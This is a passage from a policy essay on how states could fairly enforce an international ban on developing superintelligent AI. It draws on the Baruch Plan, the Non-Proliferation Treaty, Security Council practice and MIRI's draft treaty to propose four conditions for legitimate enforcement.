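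Scher and colleagues take a similar view when they write that power over their agreement should reflect "underlying geopolitical realities". They are right that a ban on superintelligence would be worthless without the United States and China. But this only justifies giving those countries a large part in carrying out decisions, and perhaps a right to refuse to fight. It does not make them better or more impartial judges of the evidence, or justify exempting them.

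### What weaker states wanted in return

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority should own or control all dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to reactors. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and had about nine. Under the plan, it would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the system of control was working. States that broke the rules would face swift punishment and could not use the Security Council veto to escape it.

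Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls. He also insisted on keeping the veto. The Soviet Union was usually outvoted at the UN, so it expected the authority to side with the United States. The American atomic test at Bikini Atoll on 1 July cannot have increased Soviet trust. In December the Commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan failed without Soviet agreement.

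Fairer terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan, because the Soviet Union was already building its own bomb, which it tested in 1949, and Stalin might have rejected any plan with serious inspections. But the plan's order of steps gave him an easy reason to refuse, since the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories while the United States still had a monopoly on the bomb. Guerreschi leads a coalition campaigning for an American-Chinese AI treaty inspired by the plan, and that treaty would have to avoid the same problem.

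Weaker states did accept unequal duties in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their arsenals, while all other members promised never to acquire one and to admit inspectors. In return, they demanded several things:

- a right to peaceful nuclear technology
- a duty on the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament in good faith, which the first joint American and Soviet draft had mentioned only in its preamble
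- a conference every five years to review how the treaty was working
- an initial term of 25 years, so that they would not be bound forever if the nuclear powers did nothing

West Germany and Japan also worried that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, and the United States and Britain offered to open their own civilian plants to inspectors.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) now has 191 parties and has probably kept the number of nuclear powers down. But India, which called it discriminatory, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea withdrew and then tested one. Many members think the nuclear powers have not met their obligations under the treaty. In 2017, 122 states adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear power has joined. The NPT gives no member the right to attack another that it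 suspects of cheating. If inspectors find a violation, the International Atomic Energy Agency's board can report it to the Security Council.

MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, is fairer than Baruch's plan in one important respect, because its ban on large training runs would bind the United States and China at the same time as everyone else. But members could keep using models they already had. If A had finished a very powerful model the month before the ban began and B had not, B could never legally catch up. The draft offers other members access to chips and safe AI, much as the NPT offers peaceful nuclear technology, but it has no equivalent of the NPT's promise to disarm.

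### Four conditions for acceptable enforcement

This history suggests that other states could accept enforcement by X against B if it met four conditions. These conditions would make enforcement fairer and easier to defend, but would not by themselves make it lawful to use force against a state that had not consented.

**The rules must bind X as well.** If X forbids B to automate AI research, A must stop automating it on the same day. A limit on new training would not be enough if A already had a system that could do the research. Scher and colleagues recognise that once such a system exists, inspectors must also control how people use it, which is harder than controlling training. If X believes equal limits would waste A's lead because A is more careful than B, X should write the safety standard into the rule and let inspectors test A against it.

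**Other states must be able to check the evidence.** In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. UN inspectors had returned to Iraq and asked for several more months. The United States invaded in March, and no one ever found the laboratories. The inspectors, who came from several countries, could have prevented the mistake if the United States had waited.

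The evidence needed to enforce a limit also exposes secrets. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections would reassure the inspecting side but could also help it spy. The two countries signed a treaty that left out underground tests, which needed inspectors most. Daley warns that better tools for analysing data-centre records would expose cheating but also reveal more about a developer's methods. A neutral technical team could reduce this problem by reporting only whether B had broken the limit, so X would not need to see B's code.

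**Someone other than X must decide whether to act.** X could supply the aircraft or hackers, just as the United States did most of the fighting for Kuwait, but it should not judge its own evidence. Y should not have a vote either, and excluding it would extend the Charter's rule on abstention to enforcement decisions. Some states on the deciding body might depend on X, as W does in the hospital example, but X would still find it harder to persuade eight of 15 governments than its own cabinet.

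**An independent body must review the action afterwards.** In 2011 the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya, and NATO's bombing helped rebels overthrow the government. Russia and China, which had abstained, thought this went far beyond what they had allowed. That October they vetoed a resolution on Syria, and Russia cited Libya as a warning. If X exceeded its permission against B, it would likewise have trouble getting permission again. After Libya, Brazil proposed closer monitoring of states that use force with the Council's permission. The reviewers should also be able to order compensation, because B might turn out to be harmless.

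MIRI's draft meets the first condition for new training runs and partly meets the second. It fails the third because X could attack before anyone else decided. It would meet the fourth only for members that could not block the review. The version on the book's site has better provisions for review, but it also lets X attack before others decide.

### Whether there would be time

Critics will say that these conditions are much too slow for AI, and the draft's own timetable supports them. It gives a member accused of cheating five days to explain itself. On Scher and colleagues' figures, a cluster of 100,000 H100s can perform about 10²⁰ operations a second, so it would pass the 10²⁴ limit in less than three hours. In five days it could perform about 4.3 × 10²⁵ operations, or 43 times the limit. The original GPT-4 exceeded 10²⁵ in 2023, though a model of that size is no longer remarkable. If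 a recursion really took days, B might finish it before a panel had reviewed the case.

One reply is to separate the quick decision to pause a system from the more serious decision to use force. Under the draft, technical staff can pause a monitored training run as soon as they see worrying behaviour, and operators must switch off chips that inspectors cannot verify. If B turned out to be innocent, it would lose some time and money from a pause, but a missile would do far more damage. States could let the pause lapse after 14 days unless the deciding body renewed it, just as American court orders issued without notice expire. Y would then have an incentive to cooperate, and its friends could not keep B running by delaying the vote.

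International bodies can also move quickly when the main powers agree. The Security Council condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day it happened, imposed sanctions four days later and authorised force within four months. Disagreement among the permanent members causes most of the Council's delays. States could shorten the process further by agreeing in advance what counts as a serious breach and what its consequences will be, as Daley also recommends.

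Speed is less valuable if the first alarm is often wrong. In the earlier example, X's report on B would be false about two times in three, so if a rule let X strike immediately, most of its strikes would be mistakes. With three months' warning, X has time to meet all four conditions.

The replies fail in one case, where Y is outside any treaty, a permanent member protects it, and B's system will be uncontrollable within days, because X cannot get a lawful decision in time. A government that believed it was in this position would probably attack anyway. It could still publish its evidence, stop once the danger had passed, and accept an outside review, including an order to pay. Other states would have more reason to treat the attack as an exception if X had already put A under the same limits.

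### Why a leader might agree

A leading state could reject treaty or Security Council enforcement because it expects to win. Daley raises this problem for a much milder arrangement, in which the United States and China would only warn each other before large training runs. A state that expected its lead to become permanent would gain little from giving such warnings. If both states expected the lead to be temporary, each might prefer some warning to an emergency race. The leading American and Chinese models have been only months apart, so neither government can be confident of staying ahead.

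Avoiding war is another reason for states to agree. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates the risk of war as low under a coordinated halt, but high under an American project to gain unilateral control over AI or if states rely on threats of sabotage. Barnett and Scher work for MIRI and favour a halt, so their ratings are not neutral, but they admit that a halt would be difficult to implement.

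The United States and China have so far agreed on much less than any of these plans. In November 2024 their presidents affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither side can inspect the other's compliance, and they set no penalty for a breach. Scher and colleagues suggest that the two countries next promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and banks, then set up secure communication channels and give each other advance notice of large training runs. None of these steps would permit X to stop B, but X could use the channels to ask Y whether the report about B was true.
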